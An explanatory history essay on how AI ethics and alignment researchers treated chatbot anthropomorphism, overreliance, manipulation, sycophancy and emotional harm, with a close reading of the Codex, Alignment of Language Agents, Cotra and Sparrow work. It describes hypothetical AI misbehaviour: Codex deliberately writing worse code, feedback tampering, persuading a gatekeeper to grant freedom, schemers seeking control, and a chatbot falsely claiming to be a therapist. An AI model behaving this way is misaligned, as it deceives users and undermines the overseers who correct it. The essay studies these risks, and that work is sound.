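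This describes flattery and emotional dependence in a single product, in a paper led from Facebook sixteen months before ChatGPT, so some people in industry had already thought of the combination. But the paper used it to illustrate a conflict of values, not as a category of harm, and excluded users' relationships with chatbots from its scope, noting that they might be harmful or beneficial. Within the three effects, the closest example to emotional harm was a chatbot that agrees with a user's statement about harming themselves. The paper reported little known research on this for conversational AI, although it cited evidence that people are particularly open with chatbots about their mental health.

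### Overreliance and misalignment in the Codex paper

*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, July 2021) described Codex, an OpenAI model trained on public code from GitHub. A version of Codex powered GitHub Copilot, which suggests code as a programmer types. The paper included a hazard analysis, a safety engineering method for finding ways a system could cause harm. Its co-authors included Jan Leike, who worked on alignment, and Miles Brundage, who worked on policy.

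"Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code", the 2021 paper on Codex, named over-reliance as a key risk of using code-generation models. Codex might suggest code that looks right but doesn't do what the user intended, and novice programmers might be especially affected. The paper proposed careful documentation, better interface design, output filters and compulsory code review. It did not treat reminders of the model's limits as enough to keep users vigilant, and it called for experiments with different interfaces, tasks and levels of programming experience. It also warned that automation bias would become harder to prevent as models improved.

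They tested Codex on tasks made up of simple steps, such as converting text to lowercase and then removing every third character. Each extra step cut the success rate by a factor of roughly two to three, so going from two steps to five would cut it by a factor of roughly 8 to 27. A human programmer who can manage two such steps should be able to manage five, so a user who judged Codex as they would a colleague, by its success on a short task, might trust it too much with a long one.

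The next subsection is about misalignment. Informally, the authors call a system misaligned if it is capable of doing what people want but "chooses" not to, and they keep the quotation marks. A system that lacks the ability is merely incompetent. To make the idea testable, they proposed that a model is misaligned if it gives one output when the user would prefer another, and meets two further conditions:

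- It is capable of giving the preferred output.
- It is capable of distinguishing situations where the user wants one output from situations where the user wants the other.

They tested this by writing solutions to 30 programming problems, each with a subtle bug, such as counting one step too many or too few. They then gave Codex new problems, some preceded by three examples with correct solutions, some by three with buggy solutions, and some by no examples. Some prompts also included an instruction to write correct code even if the earlier code was wrong. Automatic tests checked Codex's answers on 158 problems.

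Codex wrote worse code after buggy examples than after correct ones. Instructing it to write correct code helped a little but did not close the gap, which grew with model size. Because the same model did better after correct examples, the researchers concluded that it could write better code than it did after buggy ones.

That conclusion has two weak points. First, buggy examples might make the model unable to write good code in that situation. The Codex paper considers this unlikely to be a large factor, because GitHub contains plenty of code with bugs of this sort. Second, the paper's argument that Codex could tell what the user wanted relies on an untested assumption that developers could easily train the model to detect the instruction to write correct code.

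The result loosely resembles sycophancy, since the model adapts to a user's mistakes against the user's interest, but the cause is different. Codex had learned to continue code in the style of the code before it, and buggy code often precedes more buggy code. Chen and colleagues also considered future models trained on user approval, and warned that a highly capable one might write code that "looks good to the user even on careful inspection" but does something harmful. They suggested RLHF as a possible remedy for misalignment, with testing tools to help raters tell good code from bad.

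The paper explicitly connects the two subsections by giving alignment problems as one reason Codex might produce code that is plausible but wrong, which is what makes overreliance dangerous. Here, at least, the same analysis covered both users and models. The experiment involved no users, however, so it provides evidence about the model's behavior but not about whether programmers accepted the bad code.

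In July 2022 five of the Codex paper's co-authors, led by Heidy Khlaaf, published *A Hazard Analysis Framework for Code Synthesis Large Language Models*. The Codex paper had promised a fuller account of how to judge a model by the complexity of the requests it can carry out, compared with a person. The new paper used such a measure to inform its analysis of technical, social, political and economic hazards. This measure should be more useful than an average score for preventing overreliance, because users need to know which requests are too complex for the model.

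### Stanford's survey and Google's LaMDA

In August 2021 Rishi Bommasani and more than 100 colleagues, most of them at Stanford, published *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models*. (A foundation model is a large model that people adapt to many tasks.) The report's chapter on society has sections on fairness, misuse, the environment, law, economics and the ethics of scale, and its chapter on technology has a section on AI safety and alignment. The report therefore covers both ethics and alignment, but neither chapter has a section on misplaced trust or attachment.

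Romal Thoppilan and colleagues at Google named anthropomorphism in their January 2022 paper on LaMDA, a family of language models built for conversation. They thought conversation with machines would quite likely become hard to distinguish, in some respects, from conversation with people. Users might not realise they were talking to a machine, or might ascribe a personality to it, and either could leave them open to deception or manipulation. The team called for research on possible remedies.

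Five months later, Google engineer Blake Lemoine told the *Washington Post* that he believed LaMDA was sentient. He worked in the company's Responsible AI organisation and formed this belief while testing LaMDA for the instigator effect, talking to it to find out whether it used discriminatory or hateful language. Google said the evidence did not support him, put him on paid leave for breaking its confidentiality rules, and dismissed him in July 2022.

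The episode gave the public a vivid example of someone attributing a mind to a chatbot. It also suggests that technical knowledge doesn't always prevent this, although a single case can't show how often it happens. Lemoine reflected on his belief and defended it in public, so it differed from the "mindless" reaction that Kim and Sundar had described. His case is good evidence that anthropomorphism can happen, but we learn little from it about whether anthropomorphism leads to unsafe reliance, because he did nothing like skipping a doctor's appointment on LaMDA's advice.

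### Microsoft's rules and research

Microsoft dealt with overreliance through company policy and research on users. It released the second version of its Responsible AI Standard in June 2022 (Microsoft, 2022). A core group of more than 30 people, including researchers, lawyers, designers and engineers, wrote it. The Standard breaks broad principles into goals for product teams, and each goal into specific requirements. Teams must assess a system's impact on people early in development and review the assessment at least once a year. One goal, on human oversight and control, applies to every AI system.

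For *Overreliance on AI* (2022), Samir Passi and Mihaela Vorvoreanu, who study users for Microsoft, reviewed about 60 papers on why people often fail to notice AI mistakes. They define overreliance as accepting incorrect AI outputs. They observe that calls for human oversight make users "the last line of defense against AI failures", and that overreliance weakens this defence. Requiring a human in the loop can therefore create a false sense of security.

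Their goal was appropriate reliance, not just less reliance. Suppose an assistant makes 100 suggestions and 80 are correct. A user who accepts everything accepts 20 errors, while a user who rejects everything loses 80 good suggestions. A warning that made users more suspicious of every suggestion would lead them to accept fewer errors but also to reject more good suggestions, so they need help telling the good ones from the bad.

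In later work at Microsoft, Passi, Dhanorkar and Vorvoreanu (2024) reported that overreliance falls when a system gives explanations that are easy to check, criticises its own answer or expresses uncertainty in the first person. The last of these conflicts with the 2022 version of DeepMind's taxonomy, which had suggested filtering out a model's references to itself to reduce anthropomorphism. A filter that removed "I'm not sure about this" might make a chatbot seem less human but also make its mistakes harder to catch. Passi and colleagues add that measures against overreliance can increase it, so developers have to test them in each product. Vorvoreanu, Passi and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering appropriate reliance on GenAI*, turned these lessons into three design goals and a framework for product teams.

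### Which harms were widely listed

These teams listed overreliance most often, sometimes as automation bias or unsafe advice. Several also described anthropomorphism, though rarely as a separate category. When they discussed manipulation, they usually meant a person using a model to deceive someone else. They much less often raised the possibility that a chatbot might learn to manipulate its own users. They barely mentioned emotional dependence, and the only substantial discussion of it was a thought experiment. None of the teams listed sycophancy in its later, general sense.

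The harms each team listed partly reflect what it was building and could test. Codex was a tool for work, so the obvious danger was a wrong answer, which an automatic test could find. No comparable test existed for attachment. In the table, "no heading" means that a document has no section or category for the harm, though it may mention the harm in passing.

| Document | Anthropomorphism | Overreliance | Manipulation | Emotional harm |
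|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bender and colleagues, March 2021 | Readers find an intention behind the text | Discussed as automation bias | By people who misuse a model | Distress at demeaning text |
| Dinan and colleagues, July 2021 | Human-like design affects how users see a chatbot | Overlaps with the impostor effect | No heading | Agreement with self-harm; an imagined companion |
| Chen and colleagues, July 2021 | No heading | Named as a key risk | No heading | No heading |
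| Bommasani and colleagues, August 2021 | No heading | No heading | By people who misuse a model | No heading |
| Thoppilan and colleagues, January 2022 | Named | No heading | Mentioned as a result of anthropomorphism | No heading |
| Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2022 | Not the subject | The whole subject | Not the subject | Not the subject |

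## What did alignment researchers write about these harms in the same years?

Alignment researchers defined manipulation by a chatbot before any of the ethics lists included it, and by September 2021 one of them was calling approval-seeking models "sycophants". They wrote much less about users who mistake a machine for a person or come to depend on one. They were late to study conversation partly because of an older assumption that a dangerous system would act in the world, while a system that only talks could do little harm.

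### The cleaning robot and the speech system

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) illustrated accidents in machine learning with an imaginary robot that cleans an office. The robot might knock over a vase to clean faster. If its designers reward it for an environment free of mess, it might disable its own vision so that it never finds any. While trying out ways to mop, it might put a wet mop into an electrical outlet.

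The authors expected such accidents to matter more as machines became more autonomous. They wrote that systems that only give people recommendations, "such as speech systems", typically have relatively limited potential to cause harm, while a system that controls an industrial process can do damage that people cannot necessarily correct or oversee. They presented accidents as one class of problem among several and said they strongly supported work on privacy, fairness and other social effects.

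The comparison is reasonable, but it relies on people to catch bad recommendations, which someone who accepts whatever the machine suggests will not do. Research on automation had described this uncritical acceptance since the 1990s, though not with chatbots useful enough to rely on.

Kenton, Everitt and colleagues at DeepMind challenged the assumption in *Alignment of Language Agents* (2021). The paper appeared in March, the same month as *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, which it cites. They found that most earlier reviews of alignment focused on a "delegate agent", which acts on a person's behalf, often in the physical world, and drew their examples from robots, video games and simple grid-shaped worlds. Kenton and colleagues suspected that researchers had neglected "language agents", which can only produce text, because they seemed unable to do serious harm.

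A few alignment researchers had written about the danger of an AI that only talks years before the 2021 lists. In 2002 Eliezer Yudkowsky discussed whether an AI that only answers questions could talk its keeper into releasing it. In 2012 Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom concluded that such a machine, an "Oracle AI", might be safer than an unrestricted AI but would still be dangerous. But the Oracle in their paper was at least as intelligent as a person, which made it a poor guide to GPT-3.

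Kenton and colleagues dropped that requirement so that they could consider existing systems as well as future ones. They started with language for several reasons. Language models were improving quickly, and companies can usually release software faster than physical products. A machine limited to text should also be easier to control than one with arms, and people might find its explanations easier to understand, although it would still need some incentive to give true and useful ones.

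### When does a language agent deceive or manipulate?

The paper traces bad behaviour to misspecification. The problem can lie in the training data, for instance when a model learns from web text full of errors or from text that earlier language models wrote. It can also lie in the training process. A system rewarded for correct predictions might learn to make self-fulfilling ones if its answers affect the world. Or the designer may not have considered unfamiliar inputs. When asked which colourless green ideas sleep furiously, GPT-3 answered as though the question made sense.

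Kenton and colleagues adapted their definition of deception from a 2005 book on animal signals by William Searcy and Stephen Nowicki. Under their definition, a language agent deceives a person if the person registers a signal Y from it, responds in a way that benefits the agent and would be appropriate if Y meant X, and X is false. Silence can count as a signal because people expect an assistant to cooperate. Searcy and Nowicki had excluded it because nobody expects cooperation between two animals in a fight.

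A companion chatbot might tell its user that it will be lonely until she comes back. Suppose the claim is false, and she returns out of concern, as would be appropriate if it were true. Under Kenton and colleagues' definition, whether this is deception depends on whether her return benefits the chatbot, and "benefit" can mean just doing better on the training objective, such as getting a higher reward. The remark is deceptive if developers rewarded the model for frequent visits, but it is an error if the model was only imitating how people say good night and nothing in its objective depends on her return.

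The definition doesn't depend on what the machine intends, which nobody knew how to determine. It also counts white lies as deception, even when they help the person who hears them.

The definition of manipulation has a similar structure. A language agent's communication is manipulative if:

- the person registers something from the agent;
- the person responds in a way that benefits the agent; and
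- the response results from at least one of three causes: the communication bypassed the person's rational deliberation, the person adopted a faulty mental state, or the agent put the person under pressure by attaching a cost to refusal.

Kenton and colleagues took the three causes from rival philosophical accounts of manipulation and accepted any one of them, because each account alone misses some cases. Defining manipulation as trickery that produces a faulty belief, desire or emotion, for example, leaves out peer pressure and emotional blackmail.

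The paper's examples could appear in a complaint about a companion chatbot today. An agent that wants someone to do B instead of A might praise them or superficially sympathise with them, make them feel guilty or doubt their own judgement, or threaten to stop talking to them. The paper acknowledges that people would disagree about some of these examples, particularly if A is dangerous.

The definition is also very broad. It would cover graphic pictures of the effects of smoking, and perhaps a joke that briefly plants a false belief. Kenton and colleagues preferred to catch some harmless cases rather than miss harmful ones. That seems sensible for a safety test, but less so for a rule about what chatbots may do. Narrowing the definition isn't easy. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024) points out that people and AI systems told to change someone's mind will probably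 mix rational and manipulative methods. Someone who selects only the true facts that support their case is arguably using both at once.

This approach differs most from the ethics lists in requiring that the agent benefit. If an extremist uses a model to write propaganda, the manipulator is the extremist, not the model. If a company gives its chatbot a needy persona to keep subscribers, the company gains from their guilt, but the definition doesn't apply to the model unless it also gains because subscriptions or visits affect its training. This definition would help a designer looking for a flaw in an objective, but someone asking who profits from a lonely customer would need a different one.

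### Tampering with feedback and persuading the gatekeeper

Kenton and colleagues were particularly worried about two forms of manipulation. One was feedback tampering, in which an agent manipulates a person into giving it more positive feedback. This is a serious problem for any method that learns from people's ratings, including RLHF, because the ratings are supposed to correct the model. A model that can change the rater's judgement can get a higher reward without giving a better answer.

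Feedback tampering is related to sycophancy, but it involves changing the rater, while a sycophantic model can simply agree with what the rater already thinks. Flattery could be either, depending on whether it confirms raters' existing opinions or makes them more lenient.

The other worry was an agent that persuades a human gatekeeper to give it more freedom, such as unrestricted use of the internet or control of physical equipment. This worry came from older writing on Oracles, and the other 2021 lists include nothing like it. The harm starts with one person's bad decision, but the main concern is what the agent could do to everyone else afterwards.

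Kenton and colleagues suggested a possible remedy, which was to have one person talk to the agent and another evaluate it, since the evaluator might avoid the manipulation. In the case of the woman and her sister, an outsider reading the transcript might well have rated the chatbot's verdict lower than she did. Kenton and colleagues were not confident in this or any other remedy, and wrote that nobody had yet investigated how to measure or reduce manipulation by language agents specifically. They were also unsure about Irving's proposal of debate between AI systems. They hoped that lies would be harder to defend than to refute, but people sometimes find a simple lie more convincing than a complicated truth.

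In its discussion of harmful content, the paper also briefly warns that a language agent might respond badly to "troubled users" who could then harm themselves. It cites the GPT-3 test with a fictitious patient that DeepMind's taxonomy also used nine months later.

### Undue trust as a complementary issue

Kenton and colleagues confined their paper to unintended, direct harms that result from a mistake by the system's designers. They also listed other issues that they called important and complementary to their own. The list covered malicious use, the unfair distribution of benefits, worse performance for some languages and dialects, the difficulty of deciding what an ideal output would be, and job losses. It also included two issues that concern individual users, accidental misuse by someone who misunderstands the system's outputs and undue trust, especially because a system that communicates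 in natural language "could easily be mistaken for a human".

An alignment paper had named the problem by March 2021, but only to say that it would not discuss it. Its one-line description fairly summarizes DeepMind's later entry on anthropomorphism and overreliance, including how human-like language can lead to misplaced trust.

The paper separates the two subjects by who made the mistake. It counts a designer's choice of a bad objective as an alignment problem, but not a user's misjudgment of the system. However, the designer's choice can cause the user's misjudgment. If raters prefer answers that sound confident, training can make a model sound confident even when it is wrong, and users then trust it too much because of what the designer rewarded. Undue trust also makes deception easier, since an agent gains nothing from a false signal that everyone ignores.

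Four of this paper's six authors, Laura Weidinger, Iason Gabriel, Zac Kenton and Geoffrey Irving, also co-wrote DeepMind's taxonomy. Work on the two documents overlapped, and Weidinger and colleagues in turn left some long-term risks to this paper and other work on AI safety. For these four people, the division of topics can hardly have come from two communities not knowing of each other.

### Cotra's sycophants

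The word "sycophant", which later became standard, appeared in alignment writing in September 2021. In *Why AI alignment could be hard with modern deep learning*, a guest post on Holden Karnofsky's blog *Cold Takes*, Cotra (2021) asks readers to imagine an eight-year-old who has inherited a trillion-dollar company. The child has to hire an adult to run it and look after the money, but has no references or résumés and must choose using tests the child makes up.

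Some candidates are "saints", who want to help. Others are "sycophants", who will do whatever makes the child happy in the short term or satisfies the letter of the instructions. The rest are "schemers", who want control of the company for their own purposes. An eight-year-old probably can't tell them apart by testing them. A child who picks the candidate whose plans sound best could easily hire a sycophant with a terrible plan.

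In Cotra's analogy, the child is a person training a powerful model, and the candidates are models that training might produce. Training adjusts a model until it scores well, but quite different models can get the same score. She illustrates this with an invented kind of object, the "thneeb". If all the thneebs in training are red and have the same shape, a network could learn to recognise them by colour or by shape, and it will often learn the colour. Training doesn't correct this, because the network gets every example right. In the same way, high approval from human evaluators doesn't show whether a model is trying to help them or only to please them.

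Cotra gives the example of a financial adviser model that earns approval when its customers appear to make a lot of money. It might put their money into Ponzi schemes, since the returns look excellent until the scheme collapses. The evaluators could mark this behaviour down afterwards, but the model might then learn to hide its mistakes better. If it hid them well enough, the evaluators would have trouble telling it from an honest model.

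Cotra was describing a model's motive, the single-minded pursuit of approval, which differs somewhat from sycophancy as the term is now used for chatbots. The adviser doesn't have to flatter its customers or agree with their opinions, and nobody becomes attached to it. The later term describes behaviour, and a chatbot could behave that way without such a motive if its training had rewarded agreement in many ordinary conversations.

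The two ideas share a cause. In both, a model gains the approval of someone who can't fully judge its work, while failing to serve that person's needs. In Cotra's examples this person is usually an evaluator supervising important work, such as a biotechnology model that could secretly release pathogens so that it can quickly develop the cures. If a company trains a chatbot on its customers' ratings, the customers are the evaluators, so Cotra's argument applies as much to a woman asking about her sister as to a supervisor asking about a vaccine, though Cotra didn't apply it that way.

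Some later alignment writing kept Cotra's categories but concentrated on schemers. *How likely is deceptive alignment?* retells the story of the business with all three kinds of candidate, then says it is mainly about the schemers. A schemer, which waits for a chance to take control, is certainly more frightening than a sycophant. But because of this focus, a reader could know the word "sycophant" from this literature and associate it with the less important kind of failure.

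### Companion chatbots as a persuasion risk

Alignment researchers discussed companion chatbots mainly as a means of persuasion. Late in 2021, Beth Barnes wrote a long analysis of the risks of AI persuasion, which *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* cites. She doubted that a short conversation with an untrusted machine would change anyone's mind about something important. She thought people's friends and partners probably influence them much more because they spend so much time together, and that an AI companion could spend even more time with them.

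Barnes therefore proposed some tests of moderately persuasive AI that were about relationships rather than arguments. In one, a company tailors an AI companion to one person, who can talk to it as much as they like. The companion passes if, after some months, the person is about as likely as not to have formed an emotional bond with it, and it influences their opinions about as much as a charismatic, opinionated partner would.

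In another test, the person uses an assistant for everyday questions and finds that it is right whenever they can check. They then start to trust it over their friends on questions they can't check, and eventually let it choose what news they see. This is a good account of how overreliance might develop, even in a careful user. Checking the answers gives them false confidence, because an assistant can be excellent on train times and still be unreliable on politics.

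Barnes also explained how this could happen without any plan to manipulate people. Developers might train models on simple customer feedback, and customers tend to reward a system for telling them what they want to hear. The models would then reinforce users' existing beliefs, including mistaken ones. Of the 2021 alignment writing discussed here, this comes closest to the later idea of sycophancy, because Barnes identified the behaviour, the training signal that causes it and the ordinary users it harms.

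Her main concern, however, was society rather than whether the person with the companion was happier or lonelier after those months. She worried that persuasive AI would help ideologies keep their members and spread, which could make authoritarian governments more stable or leave groups unable to cooperate. She tentatively estimated that this threat was about a tenth as large as more standard alignment failures.

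In 2020 Andrew Critch and David Krueger discussed human enfeeblement, in which people gradually lose abilities as they leave more to machines. It is related to overreliance, but it is a danger even if the machines are perfectly reliable, because people might no longer be able to manage without them.

### Sparrow's rules against seeming human

The main exception to this pattern came from DeepMind in September 2022, two months before ChatGPT was released. In *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*, Glaese, McAleese and colleagues (2022) trained a chatbot called Sparrow to answer factual questions and turned part of the company's risk taxonomy into rules for it to follow.

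Anthropic researchers led by Amanda Askell had proposed in December 2021 that an assistant should be helpful, honest and harmless. Glaese and colleagues borrowed this scheme but replaced "honest" with "correct", because their methods didn't address honesty directly. They then divided the broad goals into 23 rules. Four of these dealt with what they called self-anthropomorphism:

- Sparrow must not pretend to have a body.
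- It must not build a relationship with the user.
- It must not claim to have preferences, feelings, opinions or religious beliefs.
- It must not pretend to have a human identity or life history, such as a family, memories or an age.

The paper bases all four rules on the taxonomy's entry on anthropomorphism and overreliance. Another rule barred Sparrow from giving an impression of medical authority, which would have ruled out the chatbot in the taxonomy that claimed to be a qualified therapist. The team took its harm rules from published research because the model they started with seldom produced harmful language unless provoked. In effect, they used the taxonomy as intended, to deal with a harm before it became common.

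Besides choosing between replies, raters did a second task. They received a single rule, tried to get the chatbot to break it, and then reported whether it had. The team collected 14,576 of these conversations and used them to train a model that predicted how likely it was that Sparrow had broken a given rule. Reinforcement learning then adjusted Sparrow to increase a combined score:

reward = preference score + average of the rule scores − penalties for length and bad formatting

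The first term is ordinary RLHF. The second discourages the model from pleasing raters by breaking a rule, though it averages over 23 rules, so each contributes only a small share. Both terms mattered. When the team trained for preference alone, raters liked the replies much more, but the chatbot broke the rules more often. Glaese and colleagues suggest that many raters who chose between replies had never done the rule task, so they may have picked rule-breaking replies without realising it.

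When raters tried to make Sparrow break a particular rule, it did so in 8% of conversations. This is an average over 18 rules, including the four on self-anthropomorphism, so it isn't the rate at which Sparrow claimed to have feelings. It also doesn't measure ordinary use, since few users try to make a chatbot break a particular rule. Sparrow improved on most rules, but not on those against stereotypes, subtle slights, insults, and medical and legal advice.

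The training data show more clearly how readily models presented themselves as human. Raters judged that a model had broken the rule about feelings and opinions in 41% of 4,302 ratings. The figures were 33% for claiming a human identity, 30% for claiming a body and 28% for claiming a relationship. These were the four highest rates among the 23 rules, compared with 14% for insults and 9% for threats. The rates come from many models at different stages of development, so they reveal little about the finished Sparrow. Still, it was apparently much easier to get a chatbot of that time to claim an emotion than to make a threat, as one would expect of a program trained on human writing.

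In one conversation, a user asks Sparrow for help finding a boyfriend who is kind and caring, like Sparrow. Sparrow thanks them for the compliment, says it can't feel love, and adds that it is clearly not a male. The researchers disagree about whether this is a good answer. One asks whether the remark implies that Sparrow is female, as people tend to assume about Siri. A rule can remove an explicit claim to love someone, but even the people who wrote the rules had trouble agreeing on what a remark implied.

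Sparrow's training also had little to do with how a relationship develops. Reinforcement learning scored one reply at a time. The conversations could start with a question or an exchange with a real person, but the model wrote everything that followed, including the user's part, so there was no user who could become attached to it. The evaluation measured what Sparrow said, not whether users relied on it less when it stopped claiming to have feelings. If people respond socially to fluent language even when they know a machine wrote it, the four rules might make only a modest difference.

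The team did measure trust, in a small study. After free conversations, raters called Sparrow trustworthy or very trustworthy about 69% of the time, compared with 54% for a version without training or web searches. The researchers judged about 80% of Sparrow's answers true or mostly true. These averages don't show whether raters distrusted the wrong answers, which matters for overreliance. Glaese and colleagues recognized the general problem, writing that treating truth only as a property of a model's output misses the model's effects on the minds of the people it talks to.

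Sparrow is sometimes hard to place in a history of two separate communities. The paper credits six people with the project's sociotechnical work, including the choice of rules, and all six had co-written the taxonomy. Irving was one of the project's three supervisors. Its long-term purpose came from alignment, as the team hoped that dialogue would eventually help people supervise AI systems whose work is too difficult for them to judge alone. So a warning from an ethics list became part of an alignment method within a year, at a company where the same people worked on both. None of the 23 rules prohibited Sparrow from agreeing with its user too readily. The closest was a rule against endorsing conspiracy theories.

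### Who named each harm first

Publication dates a few months apart don't show who had an idea first. DeepMind's taxonomy came out nine months after *Alignment of Language Agents*, but its authors had finished it in the summer. Both communities had also read about ELIZA. The table therefore compares early published statements about modern AI, including brief ones.

| Harm | In ethics and industry lists | In alignment writing |
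|---|---|---|
| Anthropomorphism | Bender and colleagues, March 2021: readers find an intention behind the text | Kenton and colleagues, March 2021: outside the paper's focus |
| Overreliance | Bender and colleagues, March 2021: automation bias | Critch and Krueger, 2020: enfeeblement |
| Manipulation by the system itself | Weidinger and colleagues, December 2021: part of an entry | Yudkowsky, 2002: persuading a keeper; Kenton and colleagues, March 2021: a definition |
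| Sycophancy | Dinan and colleagues, July 2021: the yea-sayer effect | Cotra, September 2021: approval-seeking models |
| Emotional harm | Dinan and colleagues, July 2021: unhealthy reliance on a companion | Kenton and colleagues, March 2021: bad responses to troubled users |

Ethics researchers did more than alignment researchers to establish anthropomorphism as a risk. Bender and colleagues explained why readers attribute a mind to fluent text, and DeepMind's taxonomy named the problem as a risk. Kenton and colleagues mentioned anthropomorphism in the same month as Bender and colleagues, but didn't analyse it. Sparrow, the first serious attempt by alignment researchers to train a model to avoid it, took its rules from the taxonomy.

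Who wrote about overreliance first depends on what the term means. If it includes a gradual loss of human abilities, alignment researchers had raised it by 2020. If it means accepting a wrong answer, as it does in most of the lists, Bender and colleagues were first among these works. OpenAI's Codex paper, whose co-authors included alignment researchers, discussed it fully four months later.

The order is reversed for manipulation, which alignment researchers warned about before ethics teams did, by years rather than months. Alignment writers had worried since at least 2002 about a machine that talks people into things. When DeepMind's taxonomy covered the subject in December 2021, it could already cite Kenton and colleagues.

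Who wrote about emotional harm first depends on the kind of harm. The alignment paper from March 2021 was earlier in discussing dangerous replies to people in crisis, although it cited a test that a group of doctors had published in 2020. Dinan and colleagues first raised dependence on a companion, in a thought experiment that July. A few months later, Barnes described an emotional bond with a chatbot, but chiefly as a way for the chatbot to change someone's opinions.

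Nobody in 2021 used the word "sycophancy" in quite its present sense. Dinan and colleagues had described the behaviour by July, but they attributed it to something other than the pursuit of approval. In September, Cotra introduced the word and described models that pursue approval, with examples that had little to do with conversation. At the end of the year, Barnes linked the behaviour to the pursuit of approval in one part of an argument about ideology. The first experiments to test language models for sycophancy came in December 2022.

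## What reasons were there for leaving these harms out of alignment?

Alignment researchers gave two reasons at the time. First, alignment dealt with systems that do something other than what people intended, whereas a user who trusts a system too much has made their own mistake. Second, a small field might do more good by working on catastrophes than on less severe harms. Two more explanations make sense in hindsight. Better models and products might have solved the problem anyway, and nobody had a good way to measure a harm such as attachment. Some remarks from 2021 and 2022 support both explanations, but neither appears in the alignment papers discussed so far as the reason for leaving out misplaced trust or dependence.

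### Whose mistake is it?

Amodei and colleagues defined an accident as a case where a designer had an objective in mind, perhaps only informally, and the system built for it produced harmful and unexpected results. They sorted accidents by where the design process went wrong. A designer might write down the wrong objective, or have the right one but lack the resources to check it often enough. This scheme has no obvious place for harm that comes from a user trusting the system too much.

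There is a good case for leaving these harms out of alignment. Suppose an assistant answers a tax question as well as it can, says that it may be wrong and suggests asking an accountant. The user files the return without asking anyone. The system did what its designer intended, so searching its reward or training data for the fault would waste a researcher's time. A clearer interface or a rule about who may sell tax advice might help, but alignment researchers have no special skill in either.

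Raji and Dobbe (2024), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*, compared the scheme with real accidents. (The newest works they cite are from 2020, so they probably made the argument before the 2021 lists appeared.) In one of these accidents, in May 2016, a Tesla on Autopilot hit a truck in Florida. The car did not identify the danger, so it neither braked nor warned its driver, who could have taken over but wasn't ready to. US crash investigators named overreliance on automation as one cause. They also faulted Tesla's method of keeping the driver engaged, which relied on monitoring his use of the steering wheel.

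In 2018 an Uber test car killed a woman in Arizona while its operator was looking at a phone. Investigators named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. They said Uber's poor oversight of its operators, which they traced to an "inadequate safety culture", was a contributing factor. Managers could review operators' behaviour afterwards, but rarely did.

In both crashes the person in the car made a mistake, and the investigators still held a company partly responsible for making that mistake likely. The same could be true of a chatbot whose manner invites more trust than it deserves. Raji and Dobbe show that user error and bad design can go together, but a defender of the narrower view could accept the investigators' findings and still say the problem belongs to human factors engineering, the study of how people use machines.

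### The chatbot that claimed to be a therapist

The fault argument works less well for an example from DeepMind's own taxonomy, in which a chatbot tells an anxious user that it is a qualified therapist. Suppose the user believes this, feels relieved and confides in it for an hour. Whether this counts as deception under the definition Kenton and colleagues adopted depends on how developers trained the chatbot.

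| Condition for deception | Trained only to predict text | Trained on its users' approval |
|---|---|---|
| The user registers a signal | Yes, the user reads the claim | Yes, the user reads the claim |
| The response would be appropriate if the claim were true | Yes, people confide in therapists | Yes, people confide in therapists |
| The claim is false | Yes | Yes |
| The response benefits the chatbot | No, trust has no effect on its objective | Yes, a relieved user rates it highly |
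| Verdict | Error | Deception |

The text predictor is only continuing the conversation as therapists do in its training text, and its training did not reward it for gaining the user's trust. The other chatbot was trained on users' ratings, so if users gave higher ratings when they thought they were talking to a professional, training made the false claim more likely.

In the second case the claim also counts as manipulation, because the user adopts a faulty mental state (a false belief about the chatbot's credentials) and responds in a way that benefits the chatbot. The text predictor does not manipulate the user either, because the definition of manipulation also requires that the system benefit.

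Kenton and colleagues included that requirement for a practical reason. Developers may never eliminate every error, because errors have many causes, including chance, but they choose what to reward, so they can stop rewarding false claims. The distinction helps engineers decide what to fix, but a false claim does the user the same harm whatever caused it.

What counts as a benefit to a model isn't always obvious. Many chatbots don't learn during a conversation, so a user cannot raise the reward of a model that has already finished training. Kenton and colleagues suggest judging benefit by the training objective, or by the goal that a model seems to pursue in unfamiliar situations. The test, then, is presumably whether training rewarded this kind of response.

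Training on approval doesn't always reward the lie, either. Suppose an honest reply earns an average rating of 0.6, while the false claim earns 0.8 from people who believe it and 0.2 from people who see through it. If a share *p* of them believe it, its average rating is

0.8*p* + 0.2(1 − *p*) = 0.2 + 0.6*p*

which is higher than 0.6 only when *p* is more than two-thirds. Paid raters who know that chatbots have no qualifications would therefore train the claim away, while anxious users looking for help might train it in. The boundary depends on who gives the approval as well as on whether developers use it.

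Even the text predictor's error may be partly its designer's fault, because a chatbot that learned from web text how to introduce itself has arguably learned from the wrong examples, a kind of misspecification. So the fault argument still applies to the taxpayer who ignored a clear warning, but not to cases where training produced the misplaced trust. It was also more convincing in early 2021, when GPT-3 was still a text predictor, than after companies trained chatbots on human approval.

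### Narrow and broad definitions of alignment

Leaving these harms out can also be justified by defining alignment by what an AI is trying to do. The best-known version of this definition comes from Paul Christiano, who had run OpenAI's language model alignment team (Filan, 2021). *Clarifying “AI Alignment”* (Christiano, 2018) calls an AI aligned with a person, H, if it "is trying to do what H wants it to do". This concerns the AI's motives, not its knowledge or ability. An AI that buys apples because it wrongly thinks H likes them, when H prefers oranges, is still aligned. Even an AI that makes moral or psychological mistakes can be aligned.

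Christiano preferred this definition because broader ones include many problems that he thought were much less urgent and probably needed totally different techniques. He still called a broader definition defensible and his own "extremely imprecise", and he had no strong view about which problem should be called "alignment", as long as the problem he was describing had some name.

Others used "alignment" more broadly. At the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, it had covered more of the technical work of making powerful AI safe. Some people later suggested using "intent alignment" for what an AI is trying to do and "outcome alignment" for whether people get what they want. Kenton and colleagues asked how to create an agent that behaves in accordance with what a human wants, and treated good intentions and competence as separate parts of this.

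If a well-meaning chatbot sounds too sure of itself and someone skips a doctor's appointment as a result, the chatbot has failed under the behavioural definition but perhaps not under Christiano's. Still, Christiano's definition excludes less than it first seems to, because a human assistant who notices that a client has mistaken him for a doctor and says nothing is not really trying to do what the client wants.

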